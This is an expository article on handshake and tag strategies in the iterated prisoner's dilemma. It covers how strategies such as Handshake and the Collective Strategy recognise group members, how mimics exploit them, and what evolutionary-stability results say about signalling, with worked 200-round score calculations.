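# Handshakes and tags in the iterated prisoner's dilemma: how strategies recognise their own group and defect against outsiders

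## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how opening moves identify a player

In the iterated, or repeated, prisoner's dilemma, a handshake is a fixed sequence of opening moves by which players recognise members of their own group. A strategy (a complete rule for choosing moves) plays the sequence in its first few rounds and checks whether its opponent did the same. If the opponent did, the strategy cooperates with it from then on; if not, it treats the opponent as an outsider and defects for the rest of the match. Game theorists have studied this kind of recognition since at least 1990 as a possible way for cooperation to get started among players who would otherwise exploit one another. Its weakness is that any outsider that knows the sequence can play it and be treated as a member.

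### The game, once and many times

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing what the other will choose. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the name and the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor invites to confess came from Albert Tucker. Four payoffs define the game, conventionally labelled T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (sucker's payoff). Their usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

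| Your move | The other plays C | The other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| C | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| D | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, you get 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating; against a defector, you get 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Two players who care only about their own scores therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The standard definition also requires 2R to exceed T + S (here, 6 > 5), so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

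Repeating the game changes the problem only if the players do not know when it will end. If both know that the match lasts exactly 200 rounds, nobody can punish a defection in round 200, so both defect there. Round 199 then has no influence on what follows, so both defect there too, and the argument runs back to the first move. With an uncertain ending, there is no known last round from which to start this argument. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, explain the effect with three simple strategies common in this literature. ALLC always cooperates, ALLD always defects, and tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

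ALLD exploits ALLC in every round, but it exploits TFT only in the first, because TFT then defects back. Suppose another round always follows with probability δ. A player who always defects against TFT gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Always cooperating gives 3/(1 − δ), which is at least as much once δ reaches one half. An opponent could also alternate D and C against TFT, and this is unprofitable only once δ reaches two thirds, which gives an expected match of three rounds. From that point, two TFT players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching strategy alone. Two ALLD players are also in a Nash equilibrium, however long the game goes on, and a population that has settled into defection cannot easily return to cooperation.

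TFT became famous through two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s, in which submitted programs all played one another. It won the first, then won a larger one with 63 entries, in which the entrants did not know how long the matches would last. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. TFT still came out on top, but it finished first in only about 63 per cent of the replays, and they found that the original field had been especially favourable to it. Most of the high scorers in that field cooperated in more than 80 per cent of their moves. A handshake strategy would have met few members of its own group there.

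### Handshake and the Collective Strategy

The simplest strategy of this type is called Handshake. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.handshake*, part of an open-source library of strategies for the game, implements it in a few lines. Handshake always plays C in round 1 and D in round 2. From round 3 onwards, it plays C if the opponent's first two moves were C and then D, and otherwise it plays D. The opponent's moves after round 2 have no effect, so an opponent that has passed this test can defect without retaliation.

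The Collective Strategy closes that gap. Li and Kendall (2009), in *A strategy with novel evolutionary features for the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, designed it after noticing that the most successful entries in recent tournaments could identify their opponents in some way. It opens with the same C, D and applies the same test, but keeps checking the opponent's moves afterwards. The version in Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.prober* counts the opponent's defections and defects permanently once the count exceeds one. It allows one defection because the signal itself contains one.

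The difference shows when an opponent gives the signal by accident, as a program that alternates C, D, C, D for 200 rounds does with its first two moves. Handshake then cooperates to the end and loses 301 to 796. The Collective Strategy also cooperates at first, but after the alternator defects in round 4, it defects from round 5 onward and wins 595 to 110. The same response to defection limits the damage from a mimic, a strategy that gives the signal on purpose and then defects.

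Handshake and the Collective Strategy each use an opponent's first two moves to classify it as a member of their group or an outsider. They are different programs, but because they share an opening, each wrongly classifies the other as a member.

Handshake's opening differs between sources. In Axelrod-Python, it cooperates and then defects (C, D). *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a strategy of the same name that defects first and then cooperates, and compares this opening to a password. The order used here is C, D, and most of the arithmetic is the same for either order.

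### What the signal costs over 200 rounds

The table shows Handshake's play in matches of 200 rounds. Each cell gives the two moves, Handshake's first, and then the two scores in the same order. The last row shows two TFT players for comparison.

| Match | Round 1 | Round 2 | Each of rounds 3 to 200 | Total scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake and Handshake | C, C: 3 and 3 | D, D: 1 and 1 | C, C: 3 and 3 | 598 and 598 |
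| Handshake and TFT | C, C: 3 and 3 | D, C: 5 and 0 | D, D: 1 and 1 | 206 and 201 |
| Handshake and ALLD | C, D: 0 and 5 | D, D: 1 and 1 | D, D: 1 and 1 | 199 and 204 |
| Handshake and ALLC | C, C: 3 and 3 | D, C: 5 and 0 | D, C: 5 and 0 | 998 and 3 |
| TFT and TFT | C, C: 3 and 3 | C, C: 3 and 3 | C, C: 3 and 3 | 600 and 600 |

The Collective Strategy would get exactly the same totals, since none of these opponents gives the signal and then defects.

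Two Handshake players each score 2 points fewer than they would if both played TFT, because they both defect in round 2 and get 1 point instead of 3. In general, members lose R − P points, here 2, for every D in their signal, however long the match is. Handshake's loss is only a third of one per cent of the score from full cooperation over 200 rounds, but nearly 7 per cent over ten.

Handshake's main losses come from its matches with outsiders. If it cooperated with TFT for all 200 rounds, each player would score 600. Instead it defects and wins the match 206 to 201. If one Handshake player and nine TFT players all play each other, Handshake beats each opponent by five points but finishes with 1,854, while each TFT player finishes with 5,001. A Handshake player cannot compete among reciprocators unless it also meets other members of its group.

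Handshake loses to ALLD by only 5 points in a match of 200 rounds, because it cooperates in round 1. Against ALLC it scores very well. Its score therefore depends heavily on which other strategies are present, more so than the score of TFT, which gets 600 points from every partner that never defects first.

### Why the signal needs a D, and where to put it

Suppose a group chose C, C as its signal. Members would lose no points when signalling to each other, but the signal wouldn't distinguish them from TFT, ALLC or any other strategy that waits for the opponent to defect first, so the group would end up cooperating with all of these. More generally, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, point out that a handshake consisting of a long run of Cs is in effect a grudger (also known as GRIM), a strategy that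 cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. Such a rule keeps out early defectors but cannot separate members from cooperative strangers.

A signal made only of Ds also fails, because the unconditional defector, ALLD, plays it too. A Handshake player with the signal D, D would accept ALLD as a member and lose the match by 2 points to 992. The only two-move signals that shut out both ALLD and the players who never defect first are C, D and D, C.

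Of these two openings, Knight and colleagues prefer the one that does not start with D, because some of the 164 strategies in their collection specifically punish a first-round defection. One of them, a lookup table produced by evolutionary training, always defects against an opponent that defected in round 1. Two of their own trained strategies developed, without prompting, openings that fit this advice (C, D and C, C, D).

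According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Jiawei Li's program, which won a 2005 contest, could have distinguished within three moves all the opponents Li expected if it had opened with D. That opening would have ruled out any cooperation with GRIM, so the program played TFT for its first six rounds, even though this identified opponents less precisely.

The order of the opening moves makes little difference to Handshake itself, because it defects against outsiders anyway. GRIM defects permanently after a D in either round. Against it, Handshake wins 206 to 201 with the opening C, D and ties at 203 with D, C. Against TFT, the D, C opening raises Handshake's score from 206 to 207, because TFT returns to cooperation for one round just as Handshake starts defecting for good. The scores against ALLC, ALLD and fellow members do not change. Defecting on the first move is a serious risk mainly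 for a strategy that tries to cooperate with outsiders after the signal fails.

### Signals made of moves, and tags

A handshake of this kind consists of moves in the game, so it affects the players' scores. A tag is a mark that both players can see before they start, and it is not a move. Axelrod-Python credits Handshake to the economist Arthur Robson, but the mutant in Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) carries a signal that does not lower its payoff, and it bases its play on whether the opponent carries the signal too. That signal is a tag in the sense used here. The library's C, D opening adapts the idea to a game where players can signal only through their moves.

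A tagged strategy with Handshake's policy, C with members and D with everyone else, can apply it from round 1. Over 200 rounds, its members each score 600 against one another, compared with 598 for Handshake's. It draws with ALLD at 200 each, where Handshake loses 199 to 204, and it scores 1,000 against ALLC. It beats TFT 204 to 199, but scores slightly less than Handshake does, because Handshake's opening C earns a round of mutual cooperation before it defects. The tag therefore avoids the points lost to signalling, which are trivial over a long match but matter in a short one. In a single round only a tag can work, because players need earlier rounds to signal through their moves.

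Tags and opening moves also differ in who can observe them and when. Every player can see a tag, including players who would like to copy it or target those who wear it. Players reveal a sequence of moves only as they make it, and they move simultaneously. By the time an outsider has seen C and then D, it has already made its own first two moves, so it can pass the test only if it knew the sequence beforehand or matched it by luck. This gives some protection against imitation within one match, but none over generations, when a strategy that happens to open with C, D can spread by copying.

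The signals available to players depend on the setting. Entrants in Axelrod's tournaments knew nothing about each other except their moves, so moves were the only possible signal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, other channels of communication seem much more likely in the real world.

### Tournament rankings and reproducing populations

Researchers judge strategies in two ways, and a handshake can do badly by one and well by the other. In a round-robin tournament, every entry plays every other entry, and sometimes a copy of itself. The organiser then ranks the entries by total score. The set of entries stays the same. In an evolutionary model, strategies that score well make up more of the next generation, so each strategy increasingly plays against successful ones.

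The most common model of selection in large populations multiplies each strategy's share by its score and divides by the average score to get its new share. For small populations, many researchers use the Moran process, which keeps the number of players constant. At each step, one player reproduces with probability proportional to its score, and its copy replaces a player chosen at random. Without new mutations, one strategy eventually fills the whole population. The probability that a given strategy does so is its fixation probability. For a single newcomer that scores the same as the others, this is 1/N, where N is the population size.

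The four strategies in the table are enough to produce a disagreement between the two methods. Let one copy each of Handshake, TFT, ALLD and ALLC play a round robin of 200-round matches, without matches against themselves. ALLD comes first with 1,408 points and Handshake second with 1,403, while TFT gets 1,000 and ALLC 603. Now start a large population with a quarter of each and let the shares change in proportion to score. ALLD gets most of its points from ALLC, and ALLC is dying out. Handshake meets more and more copies of itself. Its share goes from 25 per cent to 31, 39, 49 and 61 per cent in four generations, and nothing in this population can then stop it. (Matches between copies account for part of the change. If the tournament had included them, Handshake would have won that as well.)

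The starting mixture matters as much as the method. In a large population of only Handshake and TFT, Handshake grows if it starts above about 49.8 per cent of the population and shrinks if it starts below that. In one generation, a 40 per cent share falls to 35 and a 60 per cent share rises to 65. This agrees with a general result of Bendor and Swistak, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry summarises. As the chance of a further round approaches one, a strategy that never defects first and always retaliates at once can resist any invaders if it makes up a little over half of the population.

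Li, Hingston and Kendall conclude in *Engineering design of strategies for winning iterated prisoner's dilemma competitions* that a single competition is a poor test because its outcome depends on who takes part, and they propose running many with randomly chosen entrants. Li (2013) describes two such series in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The round-robin series has 100,000 competitions, each between ten strategies drawn from a pool of 32, and the highest average payoff wins. The evolutionary series has 10,000 competitions, each starting with twenty copies of each of six strategies, which then reproduce for 100 generations without mutation. Li describes collective strategies as especially good at keeping a population uniform once they fill it, which a round robin does not measure.

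Some uses of a handshake work in a tournament but fail in a reproducing population. A team can enter a tournament with one leader and many helpers, who recognise the leader by its opening moves and then let it exploit them. The leader scores very highly and may top the ranking. Li and colleagues point out that in a reproducing population the helpers score badly and quickly die out, leaving the leader with nobody to exploit.

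## Theory: how a signalling mutant can enter a population of defectors

In the four-strategy example, Handshake took over from a starting share of a quarter. A new strategy starts with far less, so nearly everyone it meets is an outsider. Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) explains how it can still spread, in games with more than one evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone plays it, no small group playing something else can do better. Some stable strategies leave everyone worse off than others would, yet nobody gains by abandoning them alone.

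### Robson's secret handshake

Robson's mutant carries the free signal described earlier. It plays the resident strategy against opponents without the signal, so it scores what the residents score. When an opponent also carries the signal, the mutant plays the better equilibrium. The mutant therefore never does worse than a resident, and it does better whenever it meets another mutant.

Robson's simplest illustration is a coordination game in which two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If everyone plays B, a lone player who switches to A gets nothing. Signallers who play A with one another and B with everyone else average 1 + p, where p is their share of the population, while non-signallers average 1. The signallers' share therefore grows, however small it is at the start. Once they fill the population, everyone plays A and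 nobody gains by going back to B.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, signallers can enter a population of defectors in the same way. If p is their share of the population, they average 1 + 2p, while defectors average 1. But mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game. A mimic that sends the signal and then defects gets 5 from each signaller, while signallers get only 3 from one another. Mimics therefore outgrow signallers, and everyone's payoff returns to 1. Robson concludes that the better outcome can last only for a time.

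Repetition removes this weakness, because signallers can then play TFT with one another instead of cooperating unconditionally. Over 200 rounds, a mimic that defects throughout gets 204 points from a signaller, while an honest signaller gets 600. For the repeated game, Robson writes that the argument "seems to render" the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable". This conclusion requires signallers to keep retaliating against defection after recognising each other, as the Collective Strategy does and Handshake does not.

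### An unused signal

The argument works only if no resident already gives the signal. Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, explains that Robson assumes mutants that enter together recognise one another, while residents can tell them apart only by how they play. Each new mutant may also bring a new signal, so there is always an unused one. Schlag finds the proof incomplete because Robson does not consider every possible type of mutant, and so does not fully establish that the efficient state is stable. Schlag also points out that nothing in the model, such as a cost of entry, stops the number of types from growing without limit.

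Schlag then fixes the list of messages in advance, for games in which both players always get the same payoff. If nobody in a population sends one of the messages, the members' responses to it can drift. Sooner or later they stop punishing it, and a mutant can then use it as a handshake. Such a population is stable only if it already gets the highest possible payoff.

A population that uses every message can get stuck at a lower payoff than the game allows. Consider a game with three actions, in which two players who choose the same action both get 3, 2 or 1, depending on the action, and players who choose different actions get nothing. There are ten messages, and residents send each equally often. Two residents play the action worth 2 if they sent different messages and the action worth 1 if they sent the same one, so they average 1.9. A mutant that plays the action worth 3 with its own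 kind must identify them by one of the ten messages, which a tenth of residents also send. It gets nothing from those residents and 2 from the rest, for an average of 1.8, so a small group of such mutants dies out.

Signals made of moves are also limited in number. Two opening moves allow four sequences, and every player gives one of them by playing. A population of ALLD uses only D, D, so newcomers can signal with C, D, which no one else uses. In a population with mixed openings, that sequence would already be in use. Demichelis (2012), in *Evolution towards efficient coordination in repeated games, preliminary version*, considers a population that defends itself by "babbling", making all possible moves at random for long enough that nobody can pick out a mutant. He proves that this defence eventually fails in long repeated games where the efficient outcome is an equilibrium of a single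 round. In those games, opening moves come to serve as messages, and stable populations end up close to full efficiency. The number of rounds they need for communication grows only as the square root of the game's length. The result does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of its single round.

### The threshold against ALLD

Robson's mutant signals without losing points, but Handshake loses a point by signalling in every match with a defector. Wiseman and Yilankaya show in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* that even a signal that loses points can enter a population of ALLD, although imitators can then follow. Because of the lost point, a single Handshake mutant in a very large population does worse than the defectors. The score table gives the share of the population at which Handshake starts to gain.

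Let p be Handshake's share of a large population in which everyone else plays ALLD and players meet at random for 200 rounds. Two ALLD players get 200 each, so with the other scores from that table the averages are

Handshake: 598p + 199(1 − p) = 199 + 399p

ALLD: 204p + 200(1 − p) = 200 + 4p

Handshake outscores the defectors when 199 + 399p > 200 + 4p, which simplifies to 395p > 1, so its share p must exceed 1/395, or about 0.25 per cent. Counting only matches between different players, two Handshakes are enough in a population of 100 and four in a population of 1,000.

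In a match of n rounds the threshold is 1/(2n − 5), which is about 7 per cent for ten rounds and one third for four. In a match of three rounds Handshake can never get ahead, because two Handshakes score 7 each and ALLD also scores 7 against Handshake.

Any strategy that cooperates with its own kind and stops cooperating with defectors after one round can enter a population of unconditional defectors about as easily as Handshake, whether or not it uses a signal. TFT gets 199 from ALLD, just as Handshake does, and 600 from its own kind, so its threshold is 1/397, very slightly lower than Handshake's.

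André (2023), in *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, doubts that such invasions matter in biology. The mutants gain only from meeting one another, so their advantage shrinks with their share of the population, and André argues that such a weak force matters only when all others are very weak too. He also argues that a conditional ability cannot evolve unless it is already beneficial against the residents. Neither kind of signaller meets that standard in a population of ALLD, because Handshake scores 199 where a resident scores 200, and a mutant whose signal does not lower its score only ties. The objection is serious where behaviour has to build up through small mutations, but much weaker where people write the strategies and can enter several copies at once.

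### Why TFT is harder to displace

Against TFT the same calculation gives a very different answer.

Handshake: 598p + 206(1 − p) = 206 + 392p

TFT: 201p + 600(1 − p) = 600 − 399p

Handshake is ahead only when 791p > 394, so it needs more than 394/791 of the population, the 49.8 per cent given earlier. In a population of 100, that is at least 50 players.

A newcomer's loss is how much less it scores against a resident than another resident would. Its gain is how much more it scores against another newcomer than a resident would. Any threshold of this kind is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. In the table, "tagged" is the earlier strategy that combines Handshake's policy with a visible tag.

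| Newcomer | Residents | Loss | Gain | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | ALLD | 1 | 394 | 0.25% |
| TFT | ALLD | 1 | 396 | 0.25% |
| Tagged | ALLD | 0 | 400 | any |
| Handshake | TFT | 394 | 397 | 49.8% |
| Tagged | TFT | 396 | 401 | 49.7% |

The gain is nearly the same in every row, about two points a round for almost the whole match, but the loss varies. A newcomer loses almost nothing by treating a defector as an outsider, because cooperating with it would not earn more. Against a TFT player, a newcomer could earn 600 points, but Handshake misses most of them. Signalling without losing points would hardly help, because the loss comes from how members treat outsiders.

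Robson's mutant plays the residents' own equilibrium against anyone without the signal, so it would not make this mistake. Handshake always defects against outsiders, which matches the behaviour of Robson's mutant only when the residents defect. If the residents already cooperate, Robson's mutant cooperates with them too, and the signal brings no advantage. A handshake can therefore end defection easily, but it can replace established reciprocity only if something else, such as chance or coordinated entry, first brings it to about half the population.

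### Does evolution favour efficient outcomes?

Several theorists have asked whether evolution should drive out every uncooperative strategy, as Robson's argument suggests. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, summarises work he began publishing with Drew Fudenberg in 1990. He compares average scores per round over the long run, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 for T, R, P and S. Losing one round does not affect that average, so conditional cooperators can enter a population of ALLD however small their initial share.

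Maskin warns that ALLD is unusually easy to remove. A harder case is his strategy ALT, which repeats C, D until someone breaks the pattern, and then defects forever. Two ALT players average 1 per round, half of what full cooperation gives. ALT is evolutionarily stable because a mutant that departs from the pattern gets 0 from nearly everyone it meets, and one that keeps to it does no better than the residents. The version that repeats C, D, D is also stable and averages two thirds, and adding more Ds brings the average arbitrarily close to zero.

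Handshake treats any program that alternates C and D as a member, including ALT, but it plays C in round 4, when ALT's pattern requires D. ALT then defects for the rest of the match while Handshake keeps cooperating, and with the usual payoffs Handshake loses 7 to 992 over 200 rounds. A group with a different opening would avoid this, but it would break the pattern at once and, with Maskin's payoffs, would need a third of the population to get ahead.

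Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is to let players make occasional mistakes. Consider a mutant that copies ALT exactly until a mistake breaks the pattern, and then plays C once. If the opponent also plays C in that round, both cooperate from then on. If not, the mutant defects forever, as ALT would. After the mistake, the mutant averages 0 against ALT, the same as ALT gets against itself, but almost 2 against other mutants. The mutant signals in the middle of the match, after the residents' cooperation has already collapsed, so a wasted C barely lowers its average payoff.

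From this they prove that, when mistakes are rare and players care enough about the future, any evolutionarily stable strategy in the prisoner's dilemma must be almost fully cooperative. They also prove that such strategies exist. One of them plays C in the first round, and afterwards plays C if both players made the same move in the previous round and D if they did not. The proof uses the signalling mutant to remove inefficient residents, but the strategy that ends up stable need not use a handshake, since this one has no opening signal.

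Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, the working-paper version of an article published in 1992, get a similar result without assuming that players make mistakes. Their players are finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states, and when scores tie, the machine with fewer states is favoured. They show that only outcomes with the highest total payoff are viable under their modified definition of evolutionary stability. One viable population consists entirely of a machine called TAT-FOR-TIT, which defects until its opponent also defects, then cooperates until its opponent defects, and then returns to defecting. It follows the same rule as Fudenberg and Maskin's cooperative strategy, except that it opens with D instead of C.

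That opening D is a recognition phase one round long. Binmore, reviewing Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, stresses that it is a signal two such machines use to find out whether the other can be exploited. It also solves a problem that TFT has when simpler strategies are favoured. In a population of TFT, ALLC scores just as well with one state instead of two, so it can spread, and defectors can then exploit it. TAT-FOR-TIT prevents this by exploiting ALLC in every round. But a single D is a weak signal, because ALLD also opens with D.

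Whether TAT-FOR-TIT can keep out ALLD depends on the payoffs. Against ALLD, TAT-FOR-TIT alternates between D and C, so ALLD gets P and T in turn. Schlag (1993) proves in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* that a set containing TAT-FOR-TIT is stable under certain conditions, one of which is that 2R exceeds T + P. This condition fails when T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, because both sides equal 6. Over 200 rounds, ALLD then gets 600 points against TAT-FOR-TIT, which gets only 598 against itself, so ALLD can enter.

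The result for automata also depends on the definition of stability. *In defense of DEFECT* (Volij, 2001) applies the standard definition to the same kind of machines and finds that ALLD is the only stable one. For any machine with two or more states, another of the same size makes the same moves against it but ignores what its opponent does. This blind copy can enter the population, and ALLD, which has one state, does better against the copy than the copy does against itself. Binmore and Samuelson avoid this conclusion by averaging scores over the whole population first and counting states only if the averages tie.

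Schlag's result falls between these two. He uses a standard model of selection in a large population, with a small payoff penalty for each state and a chance that the match ends after any round. ALLD is then the only single strategy that belongs to a set able to resist every small invasion. But its resistance disappears as matches get longer and the penalty shrinks, and GRIM can take over from an ever smaller share. The share Handshake needs, 1/(2n − 5), also falls as matches get longer. TAT-FOR-TIT keeps its resistance in that limit, but only if a particular type of exploiter has already tried to enter, which restricts how far blind copies can spread.

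### When players see only a partner's past

In all these results, a mutant can meet the same partner many times. Heller and Mohlin (2015), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study players who meet each partner once. Before playing, each player sees a small sample of the partner's past moves against others and can base its own move on it. Players sometimes make mistakes, and a few follow arbitrary strategies. Heller and Mohlin prove that universal defection is evolutionarily stable in this setting, whatever players can observe about past play and whatever form the mistakes take.

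A mutant here can be recognised only by its past moves, nearly all of which were against defectors. If it always defected, its record looks like everyone else's, so fellow mutants cannot recognise it and defect against it too. If it sometimes cooperated, it lost points each time. Cooperating less often does not help. Suppose a mutant cooperates with strangers with a small probability q and a partner looks at k of its past moves. The mutant's loss is proportional to q. The partner sees a C with probability about kq, and the mutant gains from this only when the partner is also a mutant. Because the loss and the expected gain both shrink in proportion to q, the loss is larger however small q is, as long as mutants are rare.

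In a repeated match, Handshake loses points on its signal once per partner, and if the partner is a member, it recovers them over the next 198 rounds. In Heller and Mohlin's model, a mutant gives up payoff with strangers to build a reputation that only its rare fellow mutants would reward, and each of them rewards it only once. Robson's mutant avoids this problem because its signal is separate from its behaviour and doesn't lower its payoff. A tag would let a mutant enter the iterated game in the same way.

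Cooperation can also be stable in this model, depending on the payoffs and on what players see. Heller and Mohlin set mutual cooperation at 1 and mutual defection at 0, and write 1 + g for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator and −l for the payoff from cooperating with a defector. If players see at least two of a partner's past moves, cooperation is stable when g is smaller than l, so that defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. A later version of the paper, *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), keeps both conclusions for players who see past moves. On this scale the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give g = 1 and l = 0.5. Defecting then gains most against partners who look cooperative, which undermines reciprocity, and defection is the only stable outcome. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation is still stable with one kind of record, which shows only whether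 a partner has defected on someone who cooperated.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), by contrast, find that when g is at least as large as l, no system of records supports anything but constant defection in a strict equilibrium, where every player does worse by changing strategy. This result does not cover Heller and Mohlin's cooperative populations, in which some players punish a single recorded defection, others do not, and both groups do equally well.

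## Theory: imitators, drift and the loss of the signal

Handshake can enter a population of ALLD because no other strategy there opens with C, D. Once Handshake has taken over, every player opens that way, and Handshake treats any mutant that copies the opening as a member. The simplest is a mimic that plays C, D and then only D.

### What a mimic earns

Against Handshake, the mimic gets 3 points in round 1, 1 point in round 2 and 5 points in each of the other 198 rounds, for a total of 994. Handshake scores 4. The table gives the 200-round scores for all the relevant pairings. Each cell shows the score of the strategy on the left.

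| | Against Handshake | Against the Collective Strategy | Against the mimic | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | 598 | 598 | 4 | 199 |
| Collective Strategy | 598 | 598 | 201 | 199 |
| Mimic | 994 | 206 | 202 | 199 |
| ALLD | 204 | 204 | 204 | 200 |

In a population of Handshake players, a lone mimic scores two thirds more than the others. Mimics stay ahead however common they become, because they get 202 points from one another while Handshake gets 4 from them. In a Moran process with 100 players, a single mimic has about a 40 per cent chance of taking over.

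The mimics then lose to ALLD, which defects from the first move. ALLD outscores the mimic both against mimics (204 to 202) and against ALLD (200 to 199). After the mimics are gone, no remaining strategy opens with C, D, and Handshake can return once it passes 0.25 per cent of the population.

A group with a different password does not need that to spread. A version of Handshake that opens with D, C scores 203 against a mimic, one point more than mimics score against one another, so it can spread among them from any starting share.

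### A succession of signals

Wiseman and Yilankaya modelled this succession. Their mutants can send a costly signal before each round of the prisoner's dilemma, and they choose their move according to whether the opponent sends the same signal. The signal is a tag because it is not itself a move. Mutants that cooperate with fellow signallers and defect against everyone else can invade a population of ALLD. Imitators that send the signal but defect against everybody can then invade the signallers. A new group with a different signal can then enter, and the cycle starts again.

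Robson's one-shot calculation changes little if sending the signal lowers a player's score by k points. Signallers with a share p of a population of defectors now average 1 + 2p − k, so they outscore the defectors, who get 1, once p exceeds k/2. Mimics then outscore the signallers as before, and once mimics have taken over, everyone gets 1 − k. If a new signal also lowers its senders' scores by k, they get 1 − k against the mimics but 3 − k against one another, so even a small group of them grows.

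In their 1999 working paper, Wiseman and Yilankaya report that cooperation occurs on average half the time as the probability of mutation goes to zero. In the abstract of the published version (2001), they say only that it occurs "a positive fraction of the time". This is compatible with one half but much weaker, so the earlier figure should not count as an established result.

When mutations are very rare, a population spends nearly all its time either cooperating or defecting, until a mutant appears that can upset that state. Cooperation would prevail half the time if a mimic took as long, on average, to appear among cooperators as a new signal took to appear among defectors. Unequal times would give a different fraction.

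Wiseman and Yilankaya also ran simulations with mutation rates above zero, in which cooperation could last for long periods. Cooperation did better when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection, and when defecting on a cooperator gained little. But in some cases a higher payoff for unilateral defection raised the level of cooperation. They call this result surprising, and it also appears in the published version.

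### Checking members after the signal

Handshake loses to mimics because it checks only the opening. The Collective Strategy uses the same opening and also accepts the mimic at first. It cooperates in round 3, where the mimic defects and gets 5. After this second defection by the mimic, the Collective Strategy defects too, and both players get 1 in each of the last 197 rounds.

The mimic wins this match 206 to 201, but members of the Collective Strategy score 598 against one another, so a lone mimic among them scores about a third as much as they do. Mimics would outscore the Collective Strategy only if they filled more than 392 of every 393 places in the population. The Collective Strategy can therefore spread among mimics once its share exceeds one in 393, or about 0.25 per cent.

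The mimic gives the right password in both cases, so the deterrent is the check on later moves. This check doesn't lower members' scores against each other, since two Collective Strategy players score the same 598 as two Handshake players.

A mimic could also cooperate for a while after the signal and defect later. If both players know that the match ends after round 200, the mimic can defect in that round and score 600 to its partner's 595. Backward induction then undoes cooperation round by round, as in any game of known length. If the ending is uncertain, defecting late raises the mimic's score only if the chance of another round is below one half, the same threshold as for always defecting against TFT.

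### How the check disappears by chance

Monitoring protects a population only while players keep doing it, and they gain nothing from it when there are no mimics. Suppose a single Handshake player appears among Collective Strategy players. It opens with C, D, the others accept it, and it scores 598 in every match, as they do. Handshake never punishes a defection after round 2, but its score doesn't suffer because nobody in this population defects after that round.

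Handshake is thus a neutral mutant. Selection neither favours nor opposes it, so its numbers rise and fall by chance. In a population of 100, a single Handshake player has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually replacing everyone else, and a 1 in 50 chance of reaching 50 copies before it dies out.

Let h be Handshake's share of the population. A rare mimic then averages

994h + 206(1 − h) = 206 + 788h

while everyone else gets about 598. The mimic is ahead once h exceeds 392/788, or 49.7 per cent. It could not have entered a population made up only of Collective Strategy players.

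In an early working paper, van Veelen named this pattern an indirect invasion. García and van Veelen explain it with the sequence mentioned earlier, in which ALLC spreads among TFT players and allows ALLD to invade. Over 200 rounds, ALLD gets 204 from TFT and 1,000 from ALLC, while residents get 600 from one another. ALLD can enter once ALLC makes up more than 396/796 of the population, again 49.7 per cent. The signal does not change this threshold, because in both cases the neutral mutant has stopped punishing.

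Mimics can invade a population without taking it over permanently. In the large-population model from the earlier examples, suppose the population starts with 80 per cent Handshake, 19 per cent Collective Strategy and 1 per cent mimics. The mimics reach about 73 per cent after 17 generations. By then Handshake is down to 8 per cent, so the mimics have few players left to exploit. The Collective Strategy, which has stayed between 16 and 20 per cent throughout, now outscores them. After 25 generations it has more than 90 per cent of the population, and most of the Handshake players, who failed to punish the mimics, have disappeared along with them.

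In the continuous-time version of this model, the mimics win permanently only if Handshake outnumbers the Collective Strategy by more than 196 to 1 when the first mimics arrive. A population of 100 can't reach that ratio while any Collective Strategy player remains, so either drift must remove them all beforehand or chance must remove the last few while the mimics are spreading.

Monitoring therefore delays the loss of protection. A lone mimic has about a 40 per cent chance of taking over 100 Handshake players, whereas a lone Handshake player has a 1 per cent chance of taking over 100 Collective Strategy players. If both mutations are equally common, the Collective Strategy should last roughly forty times as long before it loses its protection. Other neutral mutants would shorten that time, since any strategy that gives the signal but fails to punish can also remove the protection.

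A few mimics would slow the drift by giving an advantage to strategies that punish them. When mimics make up 1 per cent of the population, the Collective Strategy outscores Handshake by about 2 points in 594. Chance easily overrides an advantage that small in a population of 100, but in a population of 10,000 the advantage would usually decide the outcome.

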